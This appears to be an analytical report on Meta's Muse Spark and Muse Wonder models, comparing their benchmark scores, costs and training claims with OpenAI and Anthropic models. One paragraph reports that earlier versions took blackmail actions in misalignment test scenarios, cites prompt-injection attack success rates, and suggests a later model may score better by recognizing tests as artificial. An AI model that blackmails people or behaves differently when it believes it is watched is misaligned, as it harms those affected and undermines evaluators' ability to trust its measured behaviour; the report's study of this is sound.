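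Another measure of Meta's progress is the age of the OpenAI model that each release matched on the same version of the index. In April, Muse Spark was about level with GPT-5.2, which was four months old. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GPT-5.4, also four months old. Muse Spark 1.2 came within a point of GPT-5.5, which was three and a half months old, and 1.3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol less than two months after that model's public release. By this measure, Meta had barely gained on OpenAI by early August and then halved its lag in a month.

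Two days after releasing Muse Spark 1.3, Meta was no longer level and ranked third among companies on the index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra scored four points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The gaps in office work and coding

The agentic gap, one of two Meta had admitted in April, narrowed most clearly in office work. On the revised GDPval-AA, the April model had an Elo score of 1144, 674 points behind June's leader, Claude Fable 5, at 1818. By August, Muse Spark 1.2 had 1631, 221 points behind the new leader, Claude Opus 5, at 1852. If the test uses the chess scale, the judges would prefer the April model's work to the respective leader's about 2% of the time, and Muse Spark 1.2's about 22% of the time. Muse Spark 1.3 improved again, to 1709 at extra-high reasoning and 1754 at maximum. At maximum it also had the highest score of any model on the banking test, 52%.

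Tests that Meta couldn't have seen support this. Muse Spark 1.3 came fourth on AA-Briefcase, which has private tasks, behind two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, in which tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the weight, Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 62 to 48, but its rivals fell by similar amounts. Claude Fable 5.1 lost 13 points, Claude Opus 5 lost 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14. A model that owed its rank to familiar public tests should have lost noticeably more than its rivals.

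In coding, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 71 in July, 12 points more than the April model. That improvement accounts for almost three of the eight points it gained on the whole index. It ranked third among all models on SciCode, the test of scientific programming. Muse Spark's score on the command-line test rose from about 63% in April, an estimate based on its coding score, to 78% with version 1.1 and 85% with version 1.3.

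Muse Spark 1.1 was still well behind GPT-5.6 Sol when it worked inside a full coding tool. On the separate Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored 69 in July and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80. The two models used different tools, which may explain some of the 11-point gap.

Hacking tests, which also require many steps, showed a similar gap. Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 reproduced known software flaws in 59.0% of CyberGym tasks, up from 43.5%. Claude's score rose from 66.6% to 78.8%, so Meta's deficit shrank only from 23 points to 20. On CyScenarioBench, another agentic hacking test, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 26%.

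Meta had more success reducing the unsafe behaviour it had found in April. In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, which give a model an incentive to blackmail, the share of harmful actions fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. The success rate of single attacks in Gray Swan's prompt injection test fell from 6.1% to 0.3%. The blackmail result is harder to interpret, because Muse Spark 1.1 also scored much higher on a test of situational awareness (55.1%, up from 29.3%) and may have been better at recognizing that the scenarios were artificial.

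Some of the improvement on the index came from Muse Spark learning when not to answer. On the factual questions of AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 gave fewer correct answers than the April model (41% against 45%), but its hallucination rate fell from 73% to 38%. With the weights of version 4.1, the net effect on the index was:

(35 × 0.04) − (4 × 0.08) ≈ 1.1 points

That is an improvement for users, who are better off with no answer than with a false one, but it doesn't mean the model knew more.

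The later updates also cost more per task. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of an index task at $0.29 for Muse Spark 1.1, $0.40 for 1.2 and $0.55 for 1.3 at extra-high reasoning, although Meta charged the same price per token throughout. Muse Spark 1.2 used about 36% more output tokens than 1.1, mostly on office work. Muse Spark 1.3 was still the cheapest of the models that scored 59 or more.

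### Muse Wonder and the larger models

Meta released the promised larger models on 12 October, six months after Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called them the next step on the company's "scaling ladder" and said they build on larger base models than Muse Spark's. A base model is the result of the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions and use tools.

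Muse Wonder Full, the stronger of the two, scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). That tied it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Judging by the dates, these scores come from version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis estimated the April model's score on that version at 31, which would mean Meta gained about 25 points in six months.

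Muse Wonder is still Meta's flagship, but its second-place ranking dates from mid-October. Later that month, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0, with new coding and science tests. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 37 on the new version, below the median of 44 for models in its price range. It had ranked third overall only two months earlier.

Meta also returned to open weights, as it had said in April it hoped to do. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 35, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). In November Meta added Muse Ember, a cheap model that scored 36 on a later version of the index, so its score isn't directly comparable with Glimmer's.

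The size of a larger open-weight release is a clue to what Meta means by "small". Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. Artificial Analysis counts any open-weight model above 150 billion parameters as large. The April model may have been quite different in size.

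### Did the new training method cause the gains?

Meta kept the part of its promise that outsiders can check by releasing larger models that were much better than April's Muse Spark. This makes it unlikely that Muse Spark was a one-off success, or that Meta reached fourth place only by tuning a weak model to a few tests.

The gains are much weaker evidence for the claim about computation. The three Muse Spark updates hardly test it, because Meta described version 1.1 as building on 1.0, not as a larger model trained from scratch. Meta trained 1.1 to work inside several coding tools, delegate work to other agents and manage its memory during long tasks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes more training of this kind, along with lessons from months of use by customers. Such training could produce large gains on agentic tests even if the original method was inefficient. Meta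 didn't disclose the size or architecture of version 1.1, so those may also have changed.

Muse Wonder is a better test of Meta's promise because its base model is larger, but Meta hasn't published how much computation went into it. Meta trained the model at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Better scores can come from a more efficient method or simply from more spending, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

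Meta did publish one experiment on what the larger base model added. It ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted their scores on tasks it had targeted in the later stages of training and on unfamiliar tasks. Given its scores on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark's results would predict. Meta attributed this to the larger base model and connected the result to complaints about "benchmaxxing", or training a model to do well on popular benchmarks.

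This gives some support to Chollet's criticism of the April model, since it suggests that the smaller Muse models' scores on targeted tasks overstated how well they would handle new ones. But Meta chose both groups of tasks, and the experiment didn't include the April model. The two models probably also differed in their training data and methods, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. Testing the April claim directly would require Meta to publish how much computation went into Muse Wonder and what performance its scaling curve had predicted for that amount.
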